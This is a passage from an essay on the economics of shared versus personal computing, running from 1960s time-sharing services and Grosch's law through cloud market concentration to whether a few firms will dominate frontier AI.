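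Economies of scale hadn't disappeared, but they now depended on how many copies of a chip a company sold and much less on how big each computer was. Large machines were at a disadvantage because few customers bought them. (Training an AI model is a similar fixed cost.)

Sharpe predicted part of this in 1969. He wrote that starting production of a new circuit design cost fairly little at the time, but he expected the cost to rise as manufacturers put more circuits on each piece of silicon. He thought they might therefore make "a relatively few standardized designs" in great numbers. He treated this as a problem for computer designers and didn't connect it to Grosch's law, which he had discussed at length a few pages earlier.

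The makers of large computers eventually adopted the same mass-produced chips. A thousand ordinary processors cost about a thousand times as much as one, so g is close to 1 for a computer built from them. The equipment that connects them can push g a little lower, since a single processor doesn't need any. Shape of Code notes that today's large systems still have some economies of scale, but that these come from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs over many machines. A company gets both by buying many computers, whether it puts them in one building or in a hundred offices.

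Grosch didn't accept that small machines disproved his rule. He argued in Computerwoche that a $5,000 desktop computer might be very fast, but it would run out of work in less than a second. To do anything useful, it needed disks, more memory, a printer and software, and by then it was no longer cheap. He had a good point about the other equipment. According to one study Sharpe cites, performance per dollar was doubling every year for processors and memory, but improving by only 20 percent a year for card readers, 16 percent for tape drives and 13 percent for printers. At those rates, a dollar would buy about a thousand times as much processor performance after ten years, but only about three times as much printer performance. So sharing a printer could make sense for an office long after sharing a processor had stopped making sense. But Grosch's rule was about the cost of computing, and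 an office could share a printer without sharing a computer.

### Fewer chip factories

Building a chip factory is also a fixed cost, and a much larger one than designing a chip. A factory for the most advanced chips now costs well over $10 billion, and its equipment falls behind the leading edge within a few years. If a factory costs $15 billion and stays competitive for five years, its owner has to earn $3 billion a year to recover that cost, before paying for wages or materials. A company with $1 billion in annual sales can't afford one. Factories make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, and larger wafers also favored big producers. They reduced the cost of processing each square inch, but a company had to buy new equipment to handle them and sell enough chips to keep it in use.

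As a result, chip production became more centralized while computers spread to desks and pockets. Around 2002, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips of the time. By the early 2020s, only three could: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

More than three companies could still design the chips, because TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs. A firm can therefore sell its own processor without owning a factory. By 2017, according to Flamm, TSMC was reportedly making its newest generation of chips in large numbers for Apple. Apple could spread the design cost over all the phones it sold, and TSMC could spread the factory cost over the chips it made for Apple and its other customers.

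## What it cost users to share a machine

Grosch's law compared only the prices of computers. People who shared a large computer also had to pay for telephone lines, for the time the computer spent switching between users, and for the hours they sat thinking at a terminal. For about fifteen years, enough customers paid these costs to support a sizable industry.

### The time-sharing business

Datapro's *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services* (1971), a buyer's guide, dates the first commercial services to 1965. Time-sharing revenue grew from $20 million in 1966 to about $300 million in 1970 and $400 million in 1971. *Interactive Computing*, an online history, gives a 1968 figure of $70 million, which comes from *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry* by Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008). General Electric had over 40 percent of the 1968 total.

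Investors were too optimistic, and when the economy turned down in 1969, dozens of time-sharing companies merged, closed or moved into other work. Nearly 150 were left in the United States and Canada in 1971, and at least 28 of them were making a profit. Datapro expected revenue to reach $1.3 billion by 1975. *Business Week*'s forecast of $2.5 billion by 1973 was much too high. To reach it, revenue would have had to grow sixfold between 1971 and 1973, and it had just grown by a third in a year.

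In June 2009, people who had run some of these companies met in California to record their memories for the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009). The moderator, Burton Grad, gave 1974 revenues of $32.6 million for National CSS and $28 million for Tymshare. Chris Brook remembered about $300 million for General Electric. National CSS's revenue had grown to between $125 million and $150 million by 1979, when the business information company Dun & Bradstreet bought it. Rick Crandall of Comshare said revenue peaked in 1978 or 1979. Others at the workshop thought customers stopped buying time-sharing in the mid to late 1980s. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz put the decline slightly earlier, calling time-sharing a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolescent.

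Part of the utility forecast came true for a while. Thousands of customers bought computing over wires from machines that someone else owned. But they were mostly engineers, scientists and analysts, not households, and many firms competed to serve them. Business data processing was a much bigger market, but it brought in well under half of these firms' revenue in 1971.

### Telephone lines

Datapro warned that communications could easily be the largest item on a customer's bill, unless the supplier offered a local number. An ordinary telephone line could carry at least 4,800 bits per second, but the usual terminal, a teletype, worked at 110, so the customer paid for a whole line and used about 2 percent of its capacity. The teletype printed ten characters a second, so a page of 3,000 characters took five minutes.

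Suppliers also had less control over the lines than over any other part of the service. Crandall told the Computer History Museum workshop that he never worried about running the computers, but the network was "a nightmare". Brook said General Electric tried to predict sunspots so it could warn customers before a circuit went down.

Cheaper chips did not lower the price of a telephone call. Suppose a customer's bill is $100, of which $20 goes to communications, the share Fano reported for Project MAC. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the bill falls only to $28, because communications still cost $20. Someone who owns a computer gets the whole tenfold saving. Communications did get much cheaper by the end of the 1980s, as Grad pointed out at the workshop, but customers kept leaving, so the cost of communications can't have been the only reason.

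### Overhead and waiting

National CSS charged 40 cents for each second the computer spent running a customer's program. Its founders copied the figure from General Electric over dinner. They didn't charge for the time the computer spent managing its users, which at first took up about 70 percent of the machine. In a fully busy hour, the company could bill for 1,080 seconds, or $432. Once its programmers had cut the overhead to 20 percent, it could bill for 2,880 seconds, or $1,152.

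Brook claimed that General Electric got its overhead down to about 15 percent, compared with 85 percent for IBM's system. He was recalling a competitor's product decades later, but Datapro also found in 1971 that many systems were very inefficient. Greenberger had expected overhead to shrink as designs improved, and at these companies it did. Overhead may have slowed the industry's growth in the 1960s, but it is a poor explanation for the decline in the 1980s.

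Waiting was harder to reduce. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a job takes, including the wait, is the time it needs on the machine divided by the fraction of capacity that is free. On a computer that is 60 percent busy, a one-second job takes 2.5 seconds on average. At 90 percent it takes ten seconds, while the supplier earns 50 percent more from the same computer. Datapro noted that the heavy loads that frustrated users were often very profitable for suppliers. When a system was full, nobody else could start until a user disconnected.

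Advocates of sharing assumed that people would need the computer at unrelated times. But staff at National CSS could see coffee breaks and lunch on their usage graphs. They talked about varying the price by time of day, as Greenberger had suggested, but Dick Orenstein, one of the founders, wasn't sure they ever did.

National CSS also had several computers, each with its own users, so one could be nearly idle while people waited for another. A bigger machine helped, but Nick Rawlings recalled paying about twice as much for the same computing power. Crandall said Comshare's newer machines brought in three times the revenue of its old ones at six times the cost. General Electric bought the biggest machines it could and was happy with them, but some companies whose business depended on economies of scale had trouble achieving them.

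### Paying by the hour

In 1971 a connection usually cost $5 to $15 an hour, whether or not the computer was doing anything for the customer. Processor time was extra. Fano's 63-minute session in 1964 used 78 seconds of it, which at National CSS's original price would have cost about $31, plus $5 to $10 for the connection. (A faster computer would have needed fewer seconds.)

At these prices, trying something that probably won't work is expensive. Once people own a computer, another hour of use costs them almost nothing, so they can try it anyway. Time-sharing customers also struggled to predict what a job would cost. Tymshare billed in "Tymshare Resource Units", which Gary Myers joked that neither the customers nor most of the company understood. Its staff would run a typical program and quote the customer a price for that.

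It isn't clear how much the bills discouraged experiment. Datapro complained that employees enjoyed their terminals so much that they used them for problems they could have solved more cheaply with a slide rule. It warned that bills could rise "beyond management's wildest dreams" and recommended passwords and project charge numbers. The price may therefore have held people back mainly through their managers, who saw the bill at the end of the month.

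### Freedom from the computer department

At first, time-sharing made people less dependent on their employer's computer department. Before it, an engineer had to go through the staff of the "glass house", the room where the company kept its mainframe. With a terminal and an account at Tymshare, the engineer could write and run a program without asking the staff. Many companies that owned large computers also used outside services heavily.

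But these users depended on a supplier instead. In 1971 most commercial systems crashed once or twice a week, usually briefly. Business owners were also nervous about keeping confidential files on a distant computer that strangers also used. By the early 1980s, IBM's own time-sharing software was good enough for a company to install without much trouble, which gave computer departments a way to win back some of the work.

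People who owned their computers also had to run them. Rawlings complained at the Computer History Museum workshop that he now had to make his own backups and keep track of software versions, which he called "awful". Jeffery Stein, who ran a smaller service company, thought the shortage of trained people was a large part of why customers shared machines. In the 1960s most customers couldn't have hired enough programmers and operators even if the computers had been free. As more people learned these skills, customers had less need to get them from the company that rented them the machine.

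### Why the customers left

When Grad asked what had killed time-sharing, most participants blamed minicomputers and personal computers. Departments that did their work locally and had little need to connect to anyone else moved to minicomputers. Norm Hardy of Tymshare thought the personal computer finally ended time-sharing. Rawlings credited the personal computer's software, since nobody would pay even $5 an hour for a spreadsheet or a word processor they could run at their desk. Ann Hardy, also of Tymshare, said that Grosch's law "was repealed". They mostly agreed that the internet came too late to matter.

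In another session of the Computer History Museum workshop, Myers said that Tymshare ran tests in the late 1970s and found that a personal computer that cost about $5,000 to buy did as much as time-sharing that cost $5,000 a month. He was speaking thirty years later, and few customers can have spent that much on one person's computing, so the monthly figure may be too high. But even if time-sharing cost a tenth as much, the computer would have paid for itself in ten months.

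The industry lasted surprisingly long if the saving was so large. Tymshare's revenue was running at almost $400 million a year in the early 1980s, though part of that came from companies it had bought. Many customers probably couldn't switch yet, because early microprocessors were slow at scientific arithmetic, early personal computers had little memory, and someone still had to write the programs.

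Interactive Data, another company at the workshop, sold both economic modeling software and financial data through time-sharing. Mike Wyman said the personal computer had killed the modeling business by the late 1980s. But the company's total revenue kept rising because customers still needed its data and couldn't produce it themselves. This fits Fano's view that shared data was worth more than shared processors.

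Tymshare saw the change coming but had trouble acting on it. Its staff proposed selling personal computers that would connect to its services, but management never approved the idea. Datamation (1980), a trade magazine, reported a plan to supply customers with terminals and minicomputers linked to Tymshare's central machines. Tymshare also acquired companies in other businesses. Datapro's *All About Time-Sharing and Remote Computing Services* (1981) lists five acquisitions, including a check-guarantee service and a company that transmitted pay television. By 1984 the industry doubted its own products. The research firm INPUT (1984) wrote a report for the industry's managers to identify which traditional services "no longer appear to be successful".

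### McCarthy's second thoughts

McCarthy, who had proposed the computer utility in 1961, revisited his forecasts at least twice. In *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future* (McCarthy, 1984), a talk he prepared in 1983, he recalled expecting time-sharing to be the main way of using computers by 1965. Undergraduates at Stanford, where he taught, didn't switch from batch processing until 1976, and most other universities took even longer.

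He suggested five reasons. Nobody had a working general-purpose time-sharing system in 1961, and the first one he could buy wasn't entirely satisfactory. Time-sharing also needed more computing power than he had expected, partly because programmers preferred adding features to finding out why a system was slow. IBM left the necessary memory hardware out of every System/360 but one special model, and it became standard only in the mid-1970s. He thought the systems IBM and MIT built in the mid-1960s were both far too elaborate. Finally, his 1961 paper had given businesses no reason to want time-sharing, because he was thinking about scientists.

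McCarthy gave the example of a Stanford system on which the time to open a file was proportional to the number of files already open. If every user opens files equally often and keeps the same number open, the total time spent opening files grows with the square of the number of users. A computer five times as fast could then handle only √5, or about 2.2, times as many users if all it did was open files. This kind of inefficiency can easily cancel the savings from a larger machine, even when its hardware is better value.

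Datapro's findings support his last reason. In 1971, few small firms had anyone who could write a program, and suppliers had been slow to offer ready-made programs for jobs such as payroll.

All five reasons explain why time-sharing was late, and none involves people buying their own computers, though millions had by 1983. But McCarthy was judging time-sharing as a way of running a computer, whoever owned it. At the workshop, the historian Thomas Haigh pointed out that the others were using the same word for the technique and the business of selling it. In 1983 the business was in trouble, but the technique was still spreading, including on companies' own machines.

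In notes he added in 2000 to his 1970 talk on home terminals, McCarthy wrote, "I did not anticipate the PC." He had also underestimated how many computers people would need and hadn't imagined cheap printers.

Storage may have been the more important oversight. In 1970 he calculated that a private copy of a book on IBM's newest disk would cost $5 to $10 a month. That was far too much, so he concluded that readers would have to share copies in a central file. He expected giant laser-written files to make this affordable. But magnetic disks kept improving, and by 2000 it was much cheaper to keep a book on one's own disk than on a bookshelf.

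McCarthy did not see that the cheap electronics he was counting on to bring shared computing into the home would also make it unnecessary to share the processor. A good display console that worked over a telephone line cost about $10,000 in 1970, and he expected the price to fall to between $500 and $1,000 by 1975. In 2000 he wrote that the drop had taken longer because the terminals were too elaborate. His estimate assumed that each terminal would contain a screen, integrated-circuit memory and a minicomputer. A terminal with those parts needed only some storage and software to be a personal computer.

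### Renting time or buying a computer

How much someone saved by owning a computer depended on how often they used it. Suppose a person used a computer ten hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for three years, or 1,500 hours in total. Sharing a machine would cost $25,000, with $10,000 for the console and $15,000 for connection time at $10 an hour, the middle of Datapro's range. A personal computer would cost $5,000 at Myers's price.

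This comparison is unfair to time-sharing because nobody could buy that personal computer in 1970. The table therefore adds a cheaper version of time-sharing, with a $1,000 terminal (the highest price in McCarthy's forecast for 1975) and a connection at $5 an hour.

| Use over three years | $10,000 console, $10 an hour | $1,000 terminal, $5 an hour | $5,000 personal computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 hours (1 a week) | $11,500 | $1,750 | $5,000 |
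| 1,500 hours (10 a week) | $25,000 | $8,500 | $5,000 |
| 6,000 hours (40 a week) | $70,000 | $31,000 | $5,000 |

The figures leave out processor time, storage and telephone calls, which would make sharing more expensive, and software and repairs, which would make owning more expensive. With the cheaper terminal, sharing and owning cost the same at 800 hours of use. An office worker would pass that in five months, but a family using the computer an hour a week would need sixteen years. On cost alone, an office had good reason to buy and a household to rent, which is nearly the reverse of what people now associate with each.

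The household's choice changed when computers became cheaper than terminals. Radio Shack's 1977 computer sold for about $600 with a screen. A buyer who chose it over a $1,000 terminal saved money from the first hour, provided it could do what they wanted. It could do simple calculations and keep small files, but it couldn't show the newspapers and airline schedules that McCarthy had wanted in every home, because those required someone else's data and a way to reach it.

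Even in 1970, owning a computer was sometimes cheaper than sharing one. At 1,500 hours of use, the console and its connection cost more than a PDP-8, which had sold for $18,000 in 1965. However, the PDP-8 was much less powerful than the shared computer.

### The counterculture

Another explanation for the personal computer puts less weight on prices and more on people's desire to take computers away from the institutions that controlled them. In his 1974 book *Computer Lib*, Ted Nelson demanded "computer power to the people" and attacked the "priesthood" that ran the machines. Lee Felsenstein, later a leader of the Homebrew Computer Club, helped set up public terminals around San Francisco Bay. Several popular histories trace the personal computer to people like them, and in 1995 the writer Stewart Brand summed up the idea in a *Time* article called "We Owe It All to the Hippies".

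*Interactive Computing* argues that the counterculture was neither necessary nor sufficient. The Altair came from Ed Roberts, an Air Force veteran, and Les Solomon, who edited a hobby magazine in New York. Neither was a hippie or a radical. Orders came from all over the country, mostly from people with no connection to the movement. According to this account, these buyers had all used a computer interactively and wanted to do it more.

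Time-sharing helped create the demand for the personal computers that replaced it, because many of their early users had learned on shared machines. Dartmouth College built a time-sharing system in the 1960s and wrote the programming language BASIC for it, so that any student could use a computer. By 1971 the system had 13,000 users at fifty schools and colleges. General Electric sold time on similar systems across the country. In 1968 a mothers' club paid for a terminal at Lakeside School in Seattle, where Bill Gates and Paul Allen, who later founded Microsoft, learned to program. *The Useful Personal Computer* (2025) reports that the ready-assembled computers of 1977 had BASIC built in, which immediately attracted thousands of people who had picked up some of the language on a time-sharing system.

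Programmers wanted computers of their own long before the personal computer existed. Around 1960, programmers at MIT were staying up past midnight to get a machine to themselves. They couldn't afford to buy one until the 1970s, so cost explains the timing of the personal computer better than culture does.

Cost doesn't explain why people bought the first personal computers, though. An Altair kit cost a little under $400, which would have bought about 40 to 80 hours on a time-sharing service at $5 to $10 an hour, using a far more powerful computer that came with software. People who bought an Altair must have put a high value on owning it or building it. They may have been few, but they gave the industry an initial market. In *The Shaping of the Personal Computer*, Campbell-Kelly (2014) describes how amateur operators were the first audience for radio, and thinks broadcasting might never have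 developed without them. Hobbyists may have played a similar part in computing.

The two motives are hard to separate among ordinary users, because someone who owns a computer doesn't have to pay for another hour or ask anyone for it. Companies are easier to judge. Brook said General Electric's time-sharing revenue rose sharply in every recession, because customers took costs off their books by shutting down services they ran themselves and buying them from outside. Revenue went back to normal when the economy recovered. These customers apparently liked having their own computers, but not enough to keep paying for them when money was short.

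## The view that the utility forecast was early, not wrong

Time-sharing had mostly disappeared as a business by 1990. In 2006 Amazon started renting out storage and computers over the internet, and within a few years thousands of companies were again using machines that someone else owned. One could then argue that the utility advocates of the 1960s had been right but forty years too early.

### Carr's argument from electricity

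The business writer Nicholas Carr made this case in 2005, before most of the shift happened, in *The End of Corporate Computing*, a management journal article that he reprinted ten years later on his blog, Rough Type. He wrote that in 1902 the United States had 50,000 private generating plants and only 3,600 central stations run by utilities. Factories made their own power because the central stations were small and expensive and their direct current could travel only about a mile. Then engineers developed huge turbines, alternating current that could travel long distances, and converters that let old equipment use the new supply. Utilities produced 40 percent of American electricity in 1907, 70 percent in 1920 and 80 percent in 1930.

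Carr thought corporate data centers were like the private generators. Thousands of companies bought nearly the same equipment, hired people with the same skills to run it, and left most of its capacity unused. In six data centers that researchers studied, most of the 1,000 servers used only 10 to 35 percent of their processing power. IBM estimated that desktop computers used 5 percent of theirs. A utility could pool many customers' demand and keep its machines much busier.

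The figure for servers supports this argument better than the one for desktops. An idle server still needs electricity, cooling and someone to look after it, and a supplier that keeps its servers 60 percent busy can do the same work with a third as many as companies that keep theirs 20 percent busy. An idle desktop computer costs its owner very little. A private computer would have been idle for 98 percent of Fano's session in 1964, but people bought such computers anyway once they were cheap. Carr still expected customers to need only "input and output devices", though he allowed that some might choose to run certain programs themselves.

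He listed several kinds of company that might become the new utilities: computer makers such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems, specialized hosting firms, startups, and "Google and even Amazon.com". He warned that Microsoft and Oracle might end up selling cheap, generic software to the utilities unless they became utilities themselves.

### Five computers, or one

Late in 2006 Greg Papadopoulos, Sun's chief technology officer, argued on his blog that the world needed only five computers, a line wrongly attributed to Watson. *Only five computers?* (Dempsey, 2007) quotes his list of six candidates: Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and Salesforce. Papadopoulos wouldn't bet on any of them surviving, and he thought the largest of the five might be Chinese. He expected the industry to look like the energy business, with about half a dozen global giants, a few dozen national or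 regional companies, and some specialists. Sun hoped to sell the giants their equipment.

He used "computer" to mean all the computing equipment that one organization controlled. In a Guardian article reprinted in Dawn, he said each would have "millions of processing, storage and networking elements" spread around the world. So his forecast was about ownership, and a thousand buildings full of servers could count as one computer. Prabhakar Raghavan, Yahoo's head of research, used the word just as loosely in December 2007 when he told *Business Week* that "in a sense, there are only five computers on Earth".

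The IBM researchers Appavoo, Uhlig and Waterland were more literal, proposing in *Project Kittyhawk* a single shared computer that could run the entire internet. Nearly all the big internet companies filled their data centers with ordinary servers, which the researchers compared to building a power plant from portable generators. They hypothesized that IBM's Blue Gene/P, a supercomputer with 1,024 small computers in each rack, would be about ten times as efficient to buy and run for much of this work. In theory, one installation could have 16,384 racks, with 67.1 million processor cores in total.

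The researchers had access to only 256 of the small computers, about one 65,000th of the maximum. Starting even 128 from a central file server was almost impossible because the connections kept timing out. By 2009 their ambition had shrunk to serving "a significant fraction of the world's computation needs" (Appavoo, Uhlig and colleagues, *Kittyhawk*, 2009).

The Kittyhawk proposal was also much less centralized than it sounds. The researchers planned to let many independent users rent parts of a single machine, run their own software and compete with each other, and they didn't want one company to control it. Papadopoulos, by contrast, expected a few owners to have many machines. The researchers' claim about efficiency was close to a new version of Grosch's law. The cloud companies mostly ignored it and kept buying servers built around mass-produced processors.

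### What had changed

The communications expense that had worried Baran and Datapro had almost disappeared. In 1971 a page of 3,000 characters took five minutes to reach a teletype. A home connection of 100 million bits per second can carry the same page in about a quarter of a millisecond, usually for a flat monthly fee.

Suppliers could also fill a data center with the same kinds of chips that their customers bought, so a large installation no longer cost extra because of unusual hardware. It could then save money on other things, such as labor. If a company pays two people $100,000 a year each to look after 20 servers, it spends $10,000 a year on wages for each server. A cloud company that needs only one such person for every thousand servers would spend $100 per server.

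Customers needed a safe way to share these machines. A program called a hypervisor can divide a computer into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system. If one virtual computer crashes, the others keep running, and customers can't read each other's data unless the hypervisor has a flaw. This technique, virtualization, dates from the mainframe era, and Appavoo and colleagues wrote of a "trend to resurrect" it. By 2005 it worked on cheap servers too. Carr expected that virtualization, combined with software that pools many machines and standard ways of connecting programs, would let a utility serve companies with different existing systems.

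The last change was in what people used computers for. When a reader of Carr's 2015 reprint pointed out that solar panels were starting to decentralize electricity, Carr replied that computing might not follow, because electricity is the same whether it comes from a power plant or a roof, but information becomes more valuable when people can exchange it easily. He thought this explained much of the appeal of Facebook and of Salesforce, which sells online software for managing customers. Fano had made nearly the same argument in 1967. It is a stronger argument for central services than the one about idle processors, because it applies even to people who own all the processing power they need.

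### The forecast in each of the four respects

The number of machines has risen, contrary to what the utility advocates expected. Ericsson (2026) counted 7.47 billion smartphone subscriptions at the end of 2025, up from 7.17 billion a year earlier. There are somewhat fewer phones than subscriptions, because some phones have two, but nearly all are far more powerful than any computer of the 1960s.

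This growth may not last. Smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026 (Baburajan, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 22% in Q3 2026*). The research firm IDC expects manufacturers to ship 953 million smartphones in 2027, down from about 1.27 billion in 2025 (Baburajan, 2026, *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*). Unless people keep their phones about a third longer, the number in use will eventually fall.

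Servers have become more physically centralized. The share of data center capacity on the premises of the organizations that use it fell from 56 percent in 2018 to 32 percent at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. By then, the largest cloud and internet companies, called hyperscale operators, had 48 percent, in 1,360 large data centers. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* covers 21 such companies. Their data centers are also concentrated in a few places. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* reports that 20 states or metropolitan areas have 60 percent of hyperscale capacity, and Northern Virginia and greater Beijing alone have 17 percent.

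The same figures show that a few companies now own or control a large share of the world's servers. But the figures include servers that a search engine or social network runs for its own business, and Greenberger's utilities were supposed to sell computing to others. Most companies also kept their own machines, whereas Carr's manufacturers had scrapped their generators. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, says in CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* that capacity on companies' own premises had stayed fairly constant. If it didn't change, total capacity grew by 75 percent between 2018 and 2025, and all the growth was elsewhere.

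Spending on cloud infrastructure is the best measure of the computing that companies rent. The table shows the five largest suppliers' shares, based on Synergy data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

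Papadopoulos picked the companies fairly well. Three of his six candidates lead the market, in which the top five companies have a combined share of 69 percent. Salesforce has about 2 percent, and Yahoo and eBay don't appear in the ranking. Alibaba, the largest Chinese company, is far behind the American leaders. Amazon, which Carr introduced as "even Amazon.com", became the market leader. IBM has only about 1 percent, and Sun was bought by Oracle in 2010.

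The top three providers' joint share of the cloud market has barely changed since late 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61 percent then, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in 2025. In 2026 it was back to about 61 percent, partly because of new competitors such as SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which together had 7 percent. The market had doubled in two years, to $168 billion a quarter, so a newcomer could grow quickly without taking customers from rivals.

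The supply of phone operating systems is more concentrated than the supply of cloud computing. IDC forecasts that Google's Android and Apple's iOS will run 95 percent of the smartphones shipped in 2027. The utility advocates had no reason to predict this, since they didn't expect people to carry computers.

Personal data has moved to data centers much more than personal processing has. A defender of the forecast could reply that a phone is just a very good terminal. Carr came close to saying so in 2015, when he wrote that most personal devices were "pretty much useless" without a connection. But a 1964 terminal could only send and print characters, while a phone runs programs, processes photographs and plays video on its own processor, even when the data comes from somewhere else.

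A Microsoft employee predicted roughly this in *Trust me, the world needs more than 5 computers*, a post replying to Papadopoulos. The employee agreed that companies resembling utilities would emerge, but argued that desktop computing power wouldn't go away soon, so customers would want both. Microsoft had an interest in this outcome because it sold the software on most desktops, but the prediction was right.

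### Whether cloud computing is a utility

Mirowski (2017) objects to the comparison itself, calling the modern computer utility a myth in the subtitle of *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again*. The paper compares the time-sharing of the 1960s and 1970s with cloud computing, and questions whether a true computer utility has ever existed. People have used the term since the mid-1960s without agreeing on what it means, and now apply it to cloud computing with little justification.

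The objection is fair, because whether the forecast came true depends heavily on how "utility" is defined. If a utility is any firm that sells metered computing over wires, Amazon is one, but so was Tymshare in 1970, and the forecast came true almost immediately. If a utility also has to resemble a power company, cloud computing often doesn't qualify. Power companies sell a standard product, so a lamp works on anyone's electricity. A program written around Amazon's database service may need a lot of rewriting before it can run at Google, much as programs for IBM's mainframes did when customers wanted to leave. Power companies also usually have a legal duty to serve everyone in their area, often at prices a regulator approves, while cloud companies mostly set their own prices and choose their customers.

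Carr himself wrote that true utility computing would arrive only when an outside supplier met all of a company's computing needs. Many small firms may have reached that point, but most large ones haven't. In 2025, 36 percent of all workloads ran in the cloud and the same share ran on companies' own premises, according to an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*.

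It is also hard to say how early a forecast was if it had no date. Greenberger gave a date, 2000, but the forecast had not come true by then. Carr wrote only that the change would take years, and ended by imagining how it would look in a century. Papadopoulos gave no date. The programmer Hanselman (2007), in *The Skynet Compute Cloud*, expected computing to "conflate" within 10 to 15 years, or by 2022 at the latest, but did not say how much of it would.

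Being forty years early is expensive for investors. An investor who wants a return of 7 percent a year needs to get back 15 times the original sum after forty years. Someone who bought shares in a time-sharing company in 1969 also had no claim on Amazon's profits in 2009, however similar the two businesses were.

### Forecasts that missed the next change

Others predicted the end of the personal computer much too soon. In an October 1991 article recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, the forecaster Paul Saffo declared that the personal computer had "died this month". He cited a new alliance between Apple and IBM, which he took as an admission that the future belonged to radically different systems. Annual PC sales rose in most of the next twenty years.

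In 1995 Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, promoted the network computer, a cheaper replacement for the personal computer that would cost about $500, have no disk, and fetch its programs and files from a server. Sun and IBM both released such machines, but few people bought them. A home modem then carried 28,800 bits per second, so a 10-megabyte program would have taken about 46 minutes to download. Offices had faster networks, but by 1997 some ordinary personal computers cost less than $1,000 and could do much more. The idea worked better once connections were faster, and since 2011 manufacturers have sold Chromebooks, laptops designed mainly for using online services, though these still have their own processors and storage.

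Once cloud computing was established, some forecasters expected it to end too. The reader who wrote to Carr about solar panels in 2015 thought energy costs would break up the big data centers. The centers used a lot of electricity for cooling, the reader argued, so it would be cheaper to spread the computers among buildings that needed the heat. Carr couldn't see what would push customers and companies to make such a big change, and so far he has been right.

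In 2016 the investor Peter Levine gave a talk on the end of cloud computing. He argued that much of the work would move to "edge" devices, which process data where they collect it. A self-driving car, for example, produces too much data to send to the cloud and can't wait for a reply, because at 100 kilometers an hour it travels almost three meters in a tenth of a second. He still expected the cloud to store data and train the devices' software.

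Levine was right that self-driving cars would carry powerful computers, but this didn't end cloud computing or even slow it noticeably. RCR Wireless' *Hyperscale capacity surges on AI demand* reports that the edge's share is shrinking, but its figures cover data centers on companies' own premises and leave out cars and phones, so they aren't a fair test of his forecast. Ericsson, which sells mobile network equipment, now makes a similar forecast. It predicts a shift from centralized AI in data centers to AI agents spread across devices, vehicles and cities, but gives no date.

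### Alternation or changes in cost

These changes can look like a regular swing between central and personal computing. *The rise, fall, and resurrection of software as a service* (2009), a history column in Communications of the ACM, has such a pattern in its title. In Computerworld's *Sun CTO posits new computing era*, Papadopoulos similarly describes the industry's history as a series of phases of about ten years each, though phases don't have to alternate between the two.

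The record is too short to show that computing regularly alternates between centralized and decentralized. Work moved from shared machines to personal computers in the 1980s, and some of it moved back to shared machines after 2006. Those are the only two clear reversals, which gives a single interval of roughly 25 years. The two kinds also often grew at the same time. Spending on mainframes was still rising in 1977 while minicomputers spread, and cloud computing and smartphones both grew greatly after 2006.

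Changes in relative cost explain more. For any job, a user can compare the cost of doing it locally with the cost of doing it elsewhere and sending the data back and forth. In 1964 a processor was so expensive that sharing one was worth the price of a telephone line. By the late 1980s processors were cheap, but an hour on the line was still expensive. By 2010 both were cheap, so the choice depended more on other factors, such as staff, shared data and how much demand varied.

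This also explains why some jobs moved to the cloud and others didn't. Suppose a server costs $3,000 a year to own and $6,000 a year to rent, and customers can rent by the hour. A tax-filing company that needs 100 servers for one week of the year and 10 for the rest should rent, because owning enough for the busy week would cost $300,000 a year and renting would cost about $70,000. At the same prices, a company that needs 100 servers all year should buy, because owning them would cost $300,000 a year and renting them would cost $600,000.

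The explanation is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because a forecaster has to predict several prices at once. Ware foresaw how cheap processors would become, but no one could have predicted from that alone when bandwidth would become cheap enough for cloud computing.

The price of memory chips may now be changing the balance between devices and data centers again. IDC (2025) blamed the shortage on demand from AI data centers. Baburajan cites another research firm's figures, which put memory at 20 percent of the cost of a cheap phone's components in late 2025 and 54 percent a year later. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. If manufacturers respond by putting less memory in each phone, data centers will have to do more of the phone's work. But IDC expects the shortage to ease from the second half of 2028, and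 these forecasts have changed quickly. In February, IDC (2026) expected smartphone shipments to grow by 1.9 percent in 2027, but by November it expected them to fall by 12.6 percent.

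## The case that a few developers will hold frontier AI

The AI data centers that have made memory so expensive also show how much it costs to build and run the best models. Some economists and people in the industry infer that only a few companies will be able to keep up. They may mean that few firms will train the best models or that few will run most AI, and either could happen without the other. For example, ten companies could train equally good models on computers rented from the same three cloud providers.

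### Who predicts what

The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra make the most careful case in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They argue that the rising cost of training is "creating a growing force towards natural monopoly". They also say that a fast-growing market could offset this force, and they give no date or number of firms, so their argument is more a warning than a forecast.

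*Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the creative industries, makes the bolder forecast that the business of making general-purpose models will shrink to "two or three players". It cites the cost of data centers and training, and the feedback that users give the leading models. These are reasons to expect few firms, but they don't explain why there would be only two or three.

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which training one frontier model costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. Frontier models would become a premium product for the minority of customers who need them, and cheaper models would be good enough for everyone else. Few firms would therefore train the best models, but those firms wouldn't necessarily run most AI.

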